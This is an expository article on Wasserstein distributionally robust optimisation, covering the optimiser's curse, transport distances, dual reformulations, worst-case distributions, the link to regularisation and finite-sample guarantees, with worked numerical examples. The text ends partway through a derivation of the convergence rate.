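# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation and its out-of-sample guarantees for learning from limited data

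## Why do decisions fitted to few samples disappoint, and what does a Wasserstein ball offer?

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a decision, or fitting a statistical model, when the only information about an uncertain quantity is a limited set of past observations. It comes from operations research and has close ties to statistics and machine learning. The usual approach picks the decision that did best on average in the data. The robust method picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst probability distribution within a certain distance of the data, where the distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The decision-maker can compute this worst-case loss in advance, and under suitable conditions the expected loss on new data will, with high probability, not exceed it. Much of the interest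 in the method comes from this guarantee.

The underlying problem is a stochastic program, meaning the search for a decision x, from a set X of allowed decisions, with the lowest expected cost:

J⋆ = min over x in X of E_P[h(x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a vector of m uncertain numbers, h(x, ξ) is the cost of decision x once ξ is known, and E_P is the expectation under the true distribution P of ξ. In a portfolio problem, ξ lists next month's returns on m assets, and x gives the share of the money in each asset. The simplest cost is the negative of the portfolio's return, to which an investor who dislikes risk would add a term for risk. In a learning problem, ξ might combine a patient's measurements with a label for "ill" or "healthy", x holds the weights of a classifier that predicts the label from the measurements, and h is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse.

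In practice nobody knows P. What the decision-maker has is N independent draws from it, the training samples. The natural substitute for P is the empirical distribution P_N, which puts weight 1/N on each sample, and this leads to the problem

J_SAA = min over x in X of (1/N) Σ h(x, ξ_i)

Minimising the average loss over N samples is known as sample average approximation in operations research and empirical risk minimisation in machine learning. Ordinary least squares regression is an example. Under mild conditions, both the optimal value and the optimal decision converge to the true ones as N grows, but the method can perform poorly when N is small or moderate.

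### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an investor has 25 months of records for ten assets, whose monthly returns are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in percentage points. Because the portfolio's return is linear in the shares, sample average approximation puts all the money into the asset with the highest average return. Each asset's average over 25 months has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√25 = 0.2. The highest of ten independent standard normal draws is 1.54 on average, so the highest of the ten sample averages is about 0.31 on average. The investor therefore expects to gain about 0.31 points a month, but the true expected gain is zero whichever asset looked best.

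Each of the ten averages is an unbiased estimate, and the bias comes entirely from picking the lowest. Choosing among more assets increases the bias, and with 1,000 such assets the expected lowest average is about −0.65. More data reduces the bias slowly, since 100 months of records on ten assets only halve it, to about −0.15.

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a tutorial on the method, prove the general statement in a few lines. For any fixed decision the sample average is unbiased. Taking the minimum inside the expectation over training sets gives

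E[min over x of (1/N) Σ h(x, ξ_i)] ≤ min over x of E[(1/N) Σ h(x, ξ_i)] = J⋆

The inequality holds because the decision on the left can change with the training set, while the decision on the right must be the same for all training sets. So J_SAA lies below J⋆ on average. The true expected cost of the chosen decision can never be below J⋆, the lowest that any decision achieves. The disappointment is the sum of these two gaps. With ten equally good assets the second gap is zero, but usually both are positive.

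Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which studies it for values to be maximised. In one of their simulations, an analyst chooses among three alternatives, and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1. If the three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values lie 1 apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At a separation of 3, the shortfall is only 0.07. (The 2006 paper gave much smaller numbers for the separated cases, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The forecast is therefore furthest off when the choice hardly matters, as in the ten-asset example.

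Other fields have found the same effect and given it different names. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), lists "error maximization" in finance, "optimization bias" in stochastic programming, and overfitting in statistics and machine learning. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, consider a second problem with sample averaging more serious. At moderate N, the decision can be unstable, so that a small change in the data produces a very different decision. Portfolio allocation is the best-documented case.

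### Certificates and their reliability

Write x_N for a decision computed from the training samples. Its out-of-sample cost is E_P[h(x_N, ξ)], the expected cost on a fresh draw of ξ. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute this number, and the realistic aim is to bound it from above. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the paper that set the terms for most later work, look for a number J_N, computed from the data, with

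Prob{ E_P[h(x_N, ξ)] ≤ J_N } ≥ 1 − β

for a small β such as 0.05. They call J_N the certificate and the probability on the left its reliability. The randomness is in the training set: someone who repeated the whole exercise with fresh data many times would find the bound correct in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions. An enormous J_N is trivially reliable, so what one wants is a low certificate with a high reliability. The requirement is deliberately one-sided. As Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, put it, statisticians try to keep errors small in both directions, while a decision-maker mainly minds a cost that turns out higher than predicted.

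J_SAA is rarely a valid certificate in the ten-asset example. It is at least the true cost of 0 only if all ten sample averages are non-negative, which has probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. More data does not raise this probability. After 25 million months of records the shortfall would be tiny, but the probability would still be 1 in 1,024. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the more general point that, because of the optimiser's curse, the probability that the training cost understates the true cost does not vanish as N grows. So a convergence theorem for sample averaging, however strong, gives no certificate at any particular N.

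One remedy is to fit the decision on half of the samples, compute its average cost on the held-out half, and add a margin from Student's t-distribution. This gives a valid bound for the ten assets, because the returns are normal and the held-out average is unbiased. But the bound is loose. With 12 held-out months, a 95% certificate averages about 0.5, while the true cost is 0. Bertsimas and colleagues object that computing the decision from half the data makes the instability worse. They also object that the t-distribution is only an approximation when costs are not normal, so that for some problems the bound becomes valid only at impractically large N. These objections seem fair, although neither shows that holding out data is worse than a given alternative. Another option is Bayesian correction. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler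 themselves used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common value before anyone compares them. This requires a model of how the true values vary across decisions.

Bertsimas and colleagues also supplied the list of properties that later authors ask of a data-driven method, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn took it over:

- **Finite-sample guarantee.** For the N actually available, the certificate has reliability at least 1 − β.
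- **Asymptotic consistency.** As N grows, the certificate converges to J⋆ and the decision converges to an optimal one.
- **Tractability.** For many costs and decision sets, a computer can solve the problem in reasonable time.

Sample average approximation has the second and third properties and, apart from special cases, lacks a useful version of the first.

### Distance as transport

In the robust approach, we assume that P_N is wrong and consider how wrong it might be. To measure the error, we need a distance between probability distributions. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work of moving a grain is its mass times the distance it travels.

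For a small example, let Q₁ put probability 1/2 on the value 0 and 1/2 on the value 2, and let Q₂ put 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 3. Suppose that a mass t stays at 0. The rest of the mass at 0, which is 1/2 − t, must go to 3. The location 0 still needs 1/4 − t, which has to come from 2, and the remaining 1/4 + t at 2 moves to 3. The total cost is

3(1/2 − t) + 2(1/4 − t) + 1(1/4 + t) = 2.25 − 4t

Since t can be at most 1/4, the optimal plan leaves a quarter of the mass at 0, and the distance is 1.25. This calculation is a linear program in one variable. For two discrete distributions with more points, it is still a linear program, with one variable for each pair of origin and destination.

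In general, a transport plan π is a joint distribution of two random vectors ξ₁ and ξ₂ that have distributions Q₁ and Q₂ when taken separately. The Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1 is

W_p(Q₁, Q₂) = ( min over π of E_π[ ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖^p ] )^(1/p)

where ‖·‖ is a norm that the modeller chooses. Order 1 gives the average distance travelled. Order 2 penalises long journeys more: in the example the best plan is the same, but the distance becomes √(0.25 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.66. For the same pair of distributions a higher order never gives a smaller distance.

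The order-1 distance has a second description, due to Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which explains why it suits decision problems. The distance is the largest difference between a function's expected values under Q₁ and Q₂, taken over all functions whose slope nowhere exceeds 1. In the example, f(ξ) = ξ attains this maximum, with expectations 1 and 2.25. So if the cost of a decision changes by at most L for each unit of change in ξ, an error of ε in the distribution changes the expected cost by at most Lε.

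### The ball and the robust problem

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the data is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(P_N, Q) ≤ ε. It serves as the ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which the decision-maker wants protection. The robust problem is

J_N = min over x in X of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[h(x, ξ)]

The inner maximum is the robust cost of x. Strictly, the minimum and the maximum may be limits that no single decision or distribution attains. Authors often describe the problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and a fictitious opponent, usually called "nature", then picks the most harmful distribution in the ball. When ε = 0, the ball contains only P_N and the problem reduces to sample average approximation.

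For a portfolio held entirely in one asset, the inner maximum can be found directly. Lowering every recorded return on that asset by ε moves all the mass a distance ε, which puts the new distribution on the boundary of the ball and raises the expected cost by ε. Since the cost changes one-for-one with that asset's return, no other distribution in the ball can raise the expected cost more, so the robust cost is the sample average cost plus ε. For general costs and decisions, the maximum is taken over infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones, but in many cases it reduces to a finite convex program.

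If the ball contains the true distribution P, then the inner maximum is taken over a set that includes P, so the out-of-sample cost of the robust decision is at most J_N. The reliability of J_N as a certificate is therefore at least the probability that the ball contains P. It remains to determine how large ε must be for this probability to be high enough.

The argument holds for whichever decision the robust problem selects, regardless of the number of candidates, which is what made the naive estimate fail in the ten-asset example. However, it bounds the cost of the robust decision without showing that the sample-average decision would cost more. On that point, the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues says only that "there is reason to hope" for a low out-of-sample cost if the ambiguity set is well calibrated.

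### Why not a Kullback-Leibler ball?

To build such balls, robust optimisers at first paid more attention to the Kullback-Leibler divergence than to the Wasserstein distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each outcome. The divergence of Q from P_N is the expectation under Q of log(dQ/dP_N), and it is infinite if Q gives any probability to outcomes to which P_N gives none.

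Suppose that P is continuous, as is natural for returns or medical measurements. P_N puts all its probability on the N training samples, where P puts none, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is infinite in either direction. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, a Kullback-Leibler ball around P_N therefore contains a continuous true distribution with probability 0, whatever the ball's radius and however large N is.

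Every Wasserstein ball of radius ε > 0 around the empirical distribution contains continuous distributions. Spreading the mass of each sample evenly over a region of radius ε around it produces one, because no mass moves further than ε. A large enough ball also contains P, provided P has a finite moment of order p.

If the worst monthly loss in an investor's records is 8%, then every distribution at finite divergence from P_N gives probability zero to a loss of 9%. The robust decision can give more weight to the bad months that did happen, but none to anything worse. If the arguments of the divergence are swapped, the ball does admit new outcomes. A Wasserstein ball always admits them, but it allows less probability on outcomes farther from the data.

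Divergence balls can also provide certificates. Containing P is sufficient for a valid bound but not necessary, because the robust cost only has to exceed the true expected cost. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann report a 2019 result by Henry Lam on balls with the arguments of the divergence swapped. If the radius of these balls, measured in divergence, shrinks like 1/N, they give the least conservative upper confidence bound on an expected cost that is possible in the limit of large N. So the one-line argument above fails for Kullback-Leibler balls, but more delicate large-sample arguments can replace it. The Wasserstein ball adds a proof that works at a fixed N.

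### Origins

Optimising against a set of distributions long predates its use with data. Herbert Scarf, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and chose the order that does best under the least favourable demand distribution with those two moments. For decades, most work in the field also defined the set by fixing a few moments. This is a drawback when data is plentiful, because very different distributions can share the same moments, so even perfect knowledge of the mean and variance leaves many implausible distributions in the set. A ball around the empirical distribution can instead shrink towards a single distribution as N grows.

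Georg Pflug and David Wozabal introduced Wasserstein balls into optimisation in 2007, for portfolios whose returns can take only finitely many values. Wozabal extended the approach to continuous returns in 2012, but the resulting problem was finite and not convex, and solving it took heavy computation with no guarantee of finding the true optimum. The field grew quickly after Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn combined a finite-sample guarantee with convex reformulations that standard software can solve, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2018. Zhao and Guan published similar reformulations that year, and other groups soon extended the duality theory to much more general spaces. A survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, published in *Acta Numerica* in July 2025, gives a unified account of this work alongside moment and divergence sets.

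## How can a worst case over infinitely many distributions be computed?

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is an infinite-dimensional linear program, because the expected loss and the average transport cost are both linear in the transport plan. A computer can't search all these distributions directly, but the dual program is a search over a single number. The decision x stays fixed throughout the derivation, so we write ℓ(ξ) for h(x, ξ).

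### From transport plans to one multiplier

Every distribution Q in the ball comes with a plan that moves the mass 1/N at each training sample to one or more destinations. Let Q_i be the distribution of the destinations for the mass that starts at ξ_i. Then Q is the average of Q_1, …, Q_N, and nature's problem is to

maximise (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ)]

subject to (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[‖ξ − ξ_i‖^p] ≤ ε^p

The N distributions interact only through the transport budget ε^p. Now charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport cost, and credit nature with λ times the budget. A plan that stays within the budget loses nothing by this, so its expected loss is at most

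λε^p + (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖^p]

With the price in place of the constraint, nature can choose each Q_i separately. An average over several destinations never exceeds the value at the best one, so each expectation is at most the maximum of ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖^p over all possible ξ. This gives an upper bound on the robust cost for every λ ≥ 0, and the lowest of these bounds turns out to be exact:

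robust cost = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + (1/N) Σ max over ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖^p] }

The expression in braces is convex in λ, so a one-dimensional search finds its minimum easily once the N inner maxima are known. Each inner maximum is found by moving one sample to the point where the loss minus λ times the distance moved is greatest.

As an example, take two samples of a single number, 1 and 3, and the loss |ξ − 2| at order 1. If λ < 1, moving a sample further outwards always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the inner maxima are infinite. If λ ≥ 1, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, and both inner maxima equal the loss at the sample, which is 1. The best choice is λ = 1, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 1 + ε. Moving the samples to 1 − ε and 3 + ε attains this value.

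For the loss ξ² at order 2, a sample at a has the inner maximum λa²/(λ − 1) when λ > 1, with the maximiser at λa/(λ − 1). The average of a² over the two samples is 5, so the dual is

min over λ > 1 of { λε² + 5λ/(λ − 1) }

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1 + √5/ε, and the worst-case expectation is (√5 + ε)². At ε = 0.5 this is about 7.49, compared with a sample average of 5. The worst-case distribution multiplies both samples by 1 + ε/√5, which at ε = 0.5 moves 1 to about 1.22 and 3 to about 3.67.

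### When is the bound exact?

The derivation above proves only that the dual is an upper bound, which is enough for a valid certificate, but a loose bound would make the certificate higher than necessary. For a ball around the empirical distribution, the bound is exact. To see why, let v(b) be the highest expected loss over all transport plans with cost at most b. Mixing two plans mixes their expected losses and transport costs in the same proportions, so v is concave. If v is finite, then at any b > 0 some straight line touches the graph of v and never falls below it. Let λ be the slope of this line. Then every plan's expected loss minus λ times its transport cost is at most v(b) − λb, and adding back λb gives a dual bound of exactly v(b).

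If ξ can take only k values, finding the worst case is an ordinary linear program. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, a tutorial by Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), checks the formula in that case by writing out the dual program. The published theorems are much more general. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that the formula is exact at order 1 when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible values of ξ form a closed convex set. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allowed the centre of the ball to be any distribution, even that of a random process such as Brownian motion, and the transport cost to be something other than a power of a distance. Their theorem requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous, which means that it never jumps up as ξ moves away from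 a point, and to have a finite expectation under the central distribution.

A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a similar theorem for every order p in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Their proof constructs distributions whose expected loss approaches the dual value. Blanchet and Murthy object that this proof seems to assume a property that fails in infinite-dimensional spaces, but this does not matter when ξ is a vector of m numbers. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) later dropped semicontinuity as well, in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They require only that the loss is measurable and that an expectation can be exchanged with a maximum, and this exchange is always valid when the central distribution has N atoms. The 2024 text of *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein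 distributionally robust models* restates a separate duality theorem for a variant of the problem with an added regularisation term.

The two sides can agree and still both be infinite. Gao and Kleywegt show that this happens at every positive radius when the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance. Take ξ² again, but at order 1. From the sample at 3, nature moves a mass ε/ρ over a distance ρ. This uses the budget exactly and raises the expected loss by

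(ε/ρ)[(3 + ρ)² − 9] = ε(6 + ρ)

which has no limit as ρ grows. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1,000, a probability of 0.0005 at the value 1,003 adds 503 to an average loss of 5. At order 2 the same move would cost (ε/ρ)ρ² = ερ, far above the budget ε².

So the order has to match the loss. For the same radius, a higher order gives a smaller ball and a lower robust cost. But Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a ball of order p contains only distributions with a finite p-th moment. At order 2, the decision-maker therefore has no protection against distributions with infinite variance, which are a real concern for financial returns.

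### Reduction to a finite convex program

The dual is useful only if a computer can solve the inner maximisations, and for a general loss these are hard. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn identified a large class for which they are not. Suppose that ℓ is the maximum of K concave functions ℓ_1, …, ℓ_K. The best penalised perturbation under ℓ is then the best of K separate ones, and each ℓ_k(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖ is concave in ξ, so any local maximum is global. Introducing one auxiliary variable s_i per sample turns the dual at order 1 into

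minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i

subject to s_i ≥ max over ξ of [ℓ_k(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖] for every i and k

Standard convex duality replaces each remaining maximum with a finite number of variables and constraints. The result is simplest when the pieces are affine, ℓ_k(ξ) = ⟨a_k, ξ⟩ + b_k, and the possible values of ξ form a polytope, described by linear inequalities Cξ ≤ d. The program is then

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i

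subject to, for every i and k,

b_k + ⟨a_k, ξ_i⟩ + ⟨γ_ik, d − Cξ_i⟩ ≤ s_i

‖Cᵀγ_ik − a_k‖_* ≤ λ

γ_ik ≥ 0

The dual norm ‖z‖_* is the largest value of ⟨z, v⟩ over vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The vectors γ_ik are multipliers for the limits on ξ. They allow a smaller λ when those limits already keep ξ from moving far in the most harmful direction. If the norm measures distance as the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate changes, every constraint is linear, and standard software can solve the program for large N. The radius appears only as a coefficient in the objective, so increasing it adds no variables or constraints.

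Minimising over x as well adds no difficulty if the allowed decisions form a convex set and a_k and b_k depend linearly on x. The decision then becomes another block of variables. For example, an investor might minimise the average loss plus a multiple of the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes. With one extra variable for the threshold, this requires a loss function with only two affine pieces.

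The reduction is not always tractable or exact. If ℓ is a minimum of affine functions, the worst case for a given x is still a linear program, but optimising over x as well can make the problem non-convex. In some two-stage problems, where a second decision is made after ξ is known, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If the pieces are not concave, the convex program gives only an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. A certificate based on this bound is still valid whenever the exact one would be, but it is higher than necessary.

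### What does the worst-case distribution look like?

The dual also shows where the worst-case distribution puts its mass. Blanchet and Murthy explain that a worst-case plan moves the mass at ξ_i only to points that maximise ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_i‖^p at the optimal λ. If this λ is positive, the plan uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the ball is large enough for all the mass to move to where the loss is highest.

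If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 atoms. Gao and Kleywegt prove this by fixing the candidate destinations and optimising how to divide each sample's mass among them. This is a linear program with a single budget constraint, so it has a solution that splits the mass of at most one sample. If the loss is concave, no splitting is needed, because moving all of a sample's mass to the mean of its destinations lowers the transport cost without lowering the expected loss.

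Splitting does occur in the order-1 problem with loss ξ² if we restrict ξ to values between 0 and 10, which makes the worst-case expected loss finite. Moving mass from 3 to 10 raises the loss by 91 over a distance of 7, or 13 per unit of distance, while moving it from 1 to 10 gains only 11 per unit. The worst case therefore moves mass from 3 first. With ε = 0.5, a probability of 1/14 can move from 3 to 10, and the worst-case expected loss is 5 + 13 × 0.5 = 11.5. The worst-case distribution has three atoms, at 1, 3 and 10.

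The same greedy method gives the worst-case probability of failure. Suppose that a system fails when ξ ≥ 5. Both samples are below 5, so the empirical probability of failure is zero. At order 1 with ε = 0.5, the nearer sample, at 3, is 2 units from failure, so the budget can move a probability of 0.5/2 = 0.25 into the failure region. This is the worst-case probability of failure. In general, the worst case is found by moving samples into the failure region, nearest first, until the budget runs out partway through one of them.

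A worst-case distribution need not exist, even when the worst-case expected loss is finite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a single sample at 0 and the loss max(0, ξ − 1) at order 1. Moving probability 1/k from 0 to εk gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance ε from the sample, with an expected loss of ε − 1/k once εk exceeds 1. The supremum is ε, but no distribution attains it, because moving less mass further out always increases the expected loss. Within their class of losses, a worst case does exist if the possible values of ξ are bounded or if the loss is concave. The value of the dual is correct either way, so the missing worst case matters mainly when someone wants to use it as a stress test. At order 1, such a stress test may put a tiny probability on one extremely remote outcome.

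### Robustness as a penalty on slope

If there are no limits on ξ, the terms with C and d disappear from the linear program. What remains is the condition ‖a_k‖_* ≤ λ for every k, and s_i is just the loss at sample i. The optimal λ is the largest ‖a_k‖_*, which is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, meaning the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the same for every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant Lip(ℓ), at order 1 and with unbounded ξ:

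robust cost = (1/N) Σ ℓ(ξ_i) + ε · Lip(ℓ)

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein description of the distance, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above this value. Some distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to it, because a convex function that is steep somewhere remains at least as steep further out in the same direction. Moving a small mass very far in that direction increases the expected loss by almost Lip(ℓ) per unit of Wasserstein distance.

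If either condition fails, the formula still gives an upper bound, but it can exceed the true worst case. The Lipschitz constant of sin ξ is 1, so the formula's value keeps growing with the radius, while the robust cost never exceeds 1. In the example with cost ξ² and ξ restricted to values between 0 and 10, the Lipschitz constant is 20, and at ε = 0.5 the formula gives 15, well above the true 11.5.

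Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for linear predictors the loss need not be convex, as long as its slope approaches its Lipschitz constant L far from the data. For a classifier with weights β, if the measurements can be perturbed but the labels cannot, the worst-case expected loss is the average training loss plus εL‖β‖_*. The hinge loss of support vector machines and the logistic loss both have L = 1, so the penalty's coefficient is the radius ε of the Wasserstein ball. Penalising the size of the weights, one of the oldest remedies for overfitting, thus follows from guarding against every distribution in the ball. If the response in a regression can also be perturbed, the penalty becomes εL·max(‖β‖_*, 1), which affects the choice of β only when ‖β‖_* exceeds 1.

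The choice of norm can change the decision considerably. For a portfolio x with the linear cost −⟨x, ξ⟩, the penalty is ε‖x‖_*. If distance is Euclidean, the penalty is ε for a portfolio in one asset and ε/√10, or about 0.32ε, for equal shares in ten assets, so it favours diversification. If distance is the largest change in any single return, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute shares. This sum is 1 for every portfolio without short positions, so the penalty is the same for all of them and the robust investor buys the same portfolio as an investor who uses sample averaging.

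At order 2 the penalty depends on the slope at the data. Suppose that the gradient of the loss is itself Lipschitz, with constant H. Moving sample i by a small Δ_i then changes its loss by ⟨∇ℓ(ξ_i), Δ_i⟩, with an error of at most H‖Δ_i‖²/2. Nature wants to maximise the average of the linear terms while keeping the average of ‖Δ_i‖² below ε². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best it can do is ε times the root-mean-square gradient, which it achieves by moving each sample in proportion to the steepness of the loss there. Hence

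robust cost = (1/N) Σ ℓ(ξ_i) + ε · √[(1/N) Σ ‖∇ℓ(ξ_i)‖_*²] + an error of at most Hε²/2

For ξ² on the data {1, 3}, the gradients are 2 and 6, their root mean square is 2√5, and H = 2. The formula gives 5 + 2√5ε with an error of at most ε². The exact worst case is (√5 + ε)² = 5 + 2√5ε + ε², so the error equals this bound. At ε = 0.5, the approximation is 7.24 and the exact value is 7.49.

Order 1 therefore penalises the steepest slope anywhere, even where there are no data, while order 2 penalises, to first order in ε, the typical slope at the samples. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) bases its statistical bounds on these two identities. For some losses the order makes no difference. With samples at 1 and 3, the loss |ξ − 2| has a worst-case expected loss of 1 + ε at both orders, and the penalty on a linear loss is ε‖x‖_* at every order.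 *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives further cases in which the robust problem equals the same norm-penalised problem at every order.

Squared losses behave like ξ². For linear regression at order 2 with fixed responses, the calculation in the tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues leads to a worst-case expected loss equal to the square of the sum of the root-mean-square residual and ε‖β‖_*. If distance is the largest change in any input, minimising this loss over β gives the square-root lasso, an established method for regressions with many inputs.

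One could also minimise the average loss plus the gradient penalty instead of solving the robust problem, but Kuhn and colleagues note in their survey that such a penalty can make a convex problem non-convex. The robust cost is a maximum of expected losses, so it stays convex in x whenever the loss is, and it agrees with the penalised version up to the error term. For higher orders, *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) bounds the robust cost from above by the average loss plus penalties on successive derivatives.

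### Why the newsvendor may order the same amount at every radius

A newsvendor must choose an order quantity x before demand ξ is known. Each unsold copy costs c_o and each missed sale costs c_u, so the cost is

h(x, ξ) = c_o·max(x − ξ, 0) + c_u·max(ξ − x, 0)

As a function of demand, the cost is a V with its lowest point at x. Changing the order quantity moves the V sideways but leaves its slopes unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is max(c_o, c_u) for every x. With the order-1 Wasserstein distance and no limits on demand, the robust cost is the sample-average cost plus ε·max(c_o, c_u). The added term does not depend on x, so the robust order quantity is the sample-average one at every radius ε, and only the certificate rises with ε.

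Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit the observation to Vishal Gupta, state it for any cost that is convex in ξ and has a Lipschitz constant independent of the decision, provided that ξ can take any value in the whole space. They suggest that it may explain why sample averaging does surprisingly well out of sample in such problems. That explanation seems a little too quick to me, since two methods can agree on a poor decision. But because they agree, any guarantee for the robust order also holds for the sample-average order.

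The condition on the support matters because real demand cannot be negative. If missed sales cost at least as much as unsold copies, the result still holds, since the steepest slope is towards high demand and nature can still move mass that way without limit. Otherwise the result can fail. Suppose that c_o = 2, c_u = 1 and the two recorded demands are 1 and 3. Sample averaging orders 1 unit, at an average cost of 1. If demand could be negative, this would remain the robust order at every radius. With demand restricted to non-negative values and ε = 0.5, ordering 1 unit has a robust cost of 2, while the best order, 2/3 of a unit, has a robust cost of 1.83. The smaller order leaves fewer unsold copies if demand falls to zero, and nature can no longer offset this by pushing demand below zero.

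The order of the distance also affects the penalty. At order 2 and a small radius, the penalty depends on how many recorded demands lie on each side of x, so it varies with the decision unless c_o = c_u.

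## What does a finite-sample guarantee say, and why does the first proof need so much data?

We can compute the robust cost for any radius, but it is a trustworthy bound only if the radius is large enough. The first finite-sample theorem for Wasserstein balls, due to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, uses a radius so large that the ball probably contains the true distribution. Once the radius is known, the proof takes two lines. However, when ξ has many components, this radius shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

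### What the theorem promises

Let J_N be the optimal value and x_N an optimal decision of the robust problem, with an order-1 ball of radius ε_N(β) around the training data. If the true distribution P has light tails, in a sense defined below, then for every N the certificate J_N has a reliability of at least 1 − β. As before, reliability is a probability over training sets of N independent draws from a fixed P. The decision x_N, its out-of-sample cost and the certificate J_N all vary with the training set.

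The out-of-sample cost is an average over new values of ξ, so a certificate limits the expected loss and not the loss in any one month. An investor with a valid certificate of a 2% loss may still lose 10% next month. The theorem also assumes nothing about the cost function, so a valid certificate can be infinite and therefore useless. This happens for the cost ξ² with the Wasserstein distance of order 1, where the robust cost is infinite at every positive radius.

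### The radius and the proof

The light-tail assumption is that for some exponent a > 1

A = E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)] < ∞

Every bounded ξ satisfies it, and a normal distribution satisfies it for any a below 2. The exponential distribution narrowly fails, because exp(ξ^a) grows faster than the density falls. Lognormal and power-law distributions also fail.

Under this assumption, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can use an inequality from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For m ≠ 2 and every N, it bounds the probability that the empirical distribution is far from the true one:

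Prob{ W_1(P, P_N) ≥ ε } ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max{m,2}) if ε ≤ 1

Prob{ W_1(P, P_N) ≥ ε } ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^a) if ε > 1

The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and m. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives the radius

ε_N(β) = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max{m,2})

whenever N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂. For smaller N the radius exceeds 1 and the exponent is 1/a.

With this radius, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, the robust cost of every decision, including x_N, is at least that decision's true expected cost, which completes the proof.

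Because the bound covers all decisions at once, an investor could look at the data, reject x_N and choose another portfolio on a hunch. The robust cost of that portfolio would still be a valid bound, on the same event and with the same probability.

The radius depends on A, a property of the unknown P, so the decision-maker needs an upper bound on A from outside the data. Such a bound is easy to find if ξ lies in a known box. Otherwise the guarantee requires an assumption about the tails of P that N samples can't confirm.

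Heavier tails need not increase the required radius much. Fournier and Guillin also treat distributions with only finitely many moments, for which the bound on the failure probability has an extra term that falls like a power of Nε. With slightly more than four finite moments, this term requires a radius of about N^(−3/4) β^(−1/4). If we set all constants to 1, a thousand samples and β = 0.05 give a radius of about 0.01 for this term, compared with 0.56 for the main term in ten dimensions.

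### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent max{m, 2} has a simple origin in Fournier and Guillin's method, which compares P and P_N at many scales at once. Suppose that ξ lies in a cube of side 1, and cut this cube into 2^(mℓ) small cubes of side 2^(−ℓ). A small cube that has probability q under P receives a share of the samples that differs from q by about √(q/N). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these errors add up to at most √(2^(mℓ)/N) over all the small cubes. Moving mass between neighbouring small cubes corrects them, over distances of about 2^(−ℓ). The transport cost at scale ℓ is therefore of order

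2^(−ℓ) · √(2^(mℓ)/N) = 2^((m/2 − 1)ℓ) / √N

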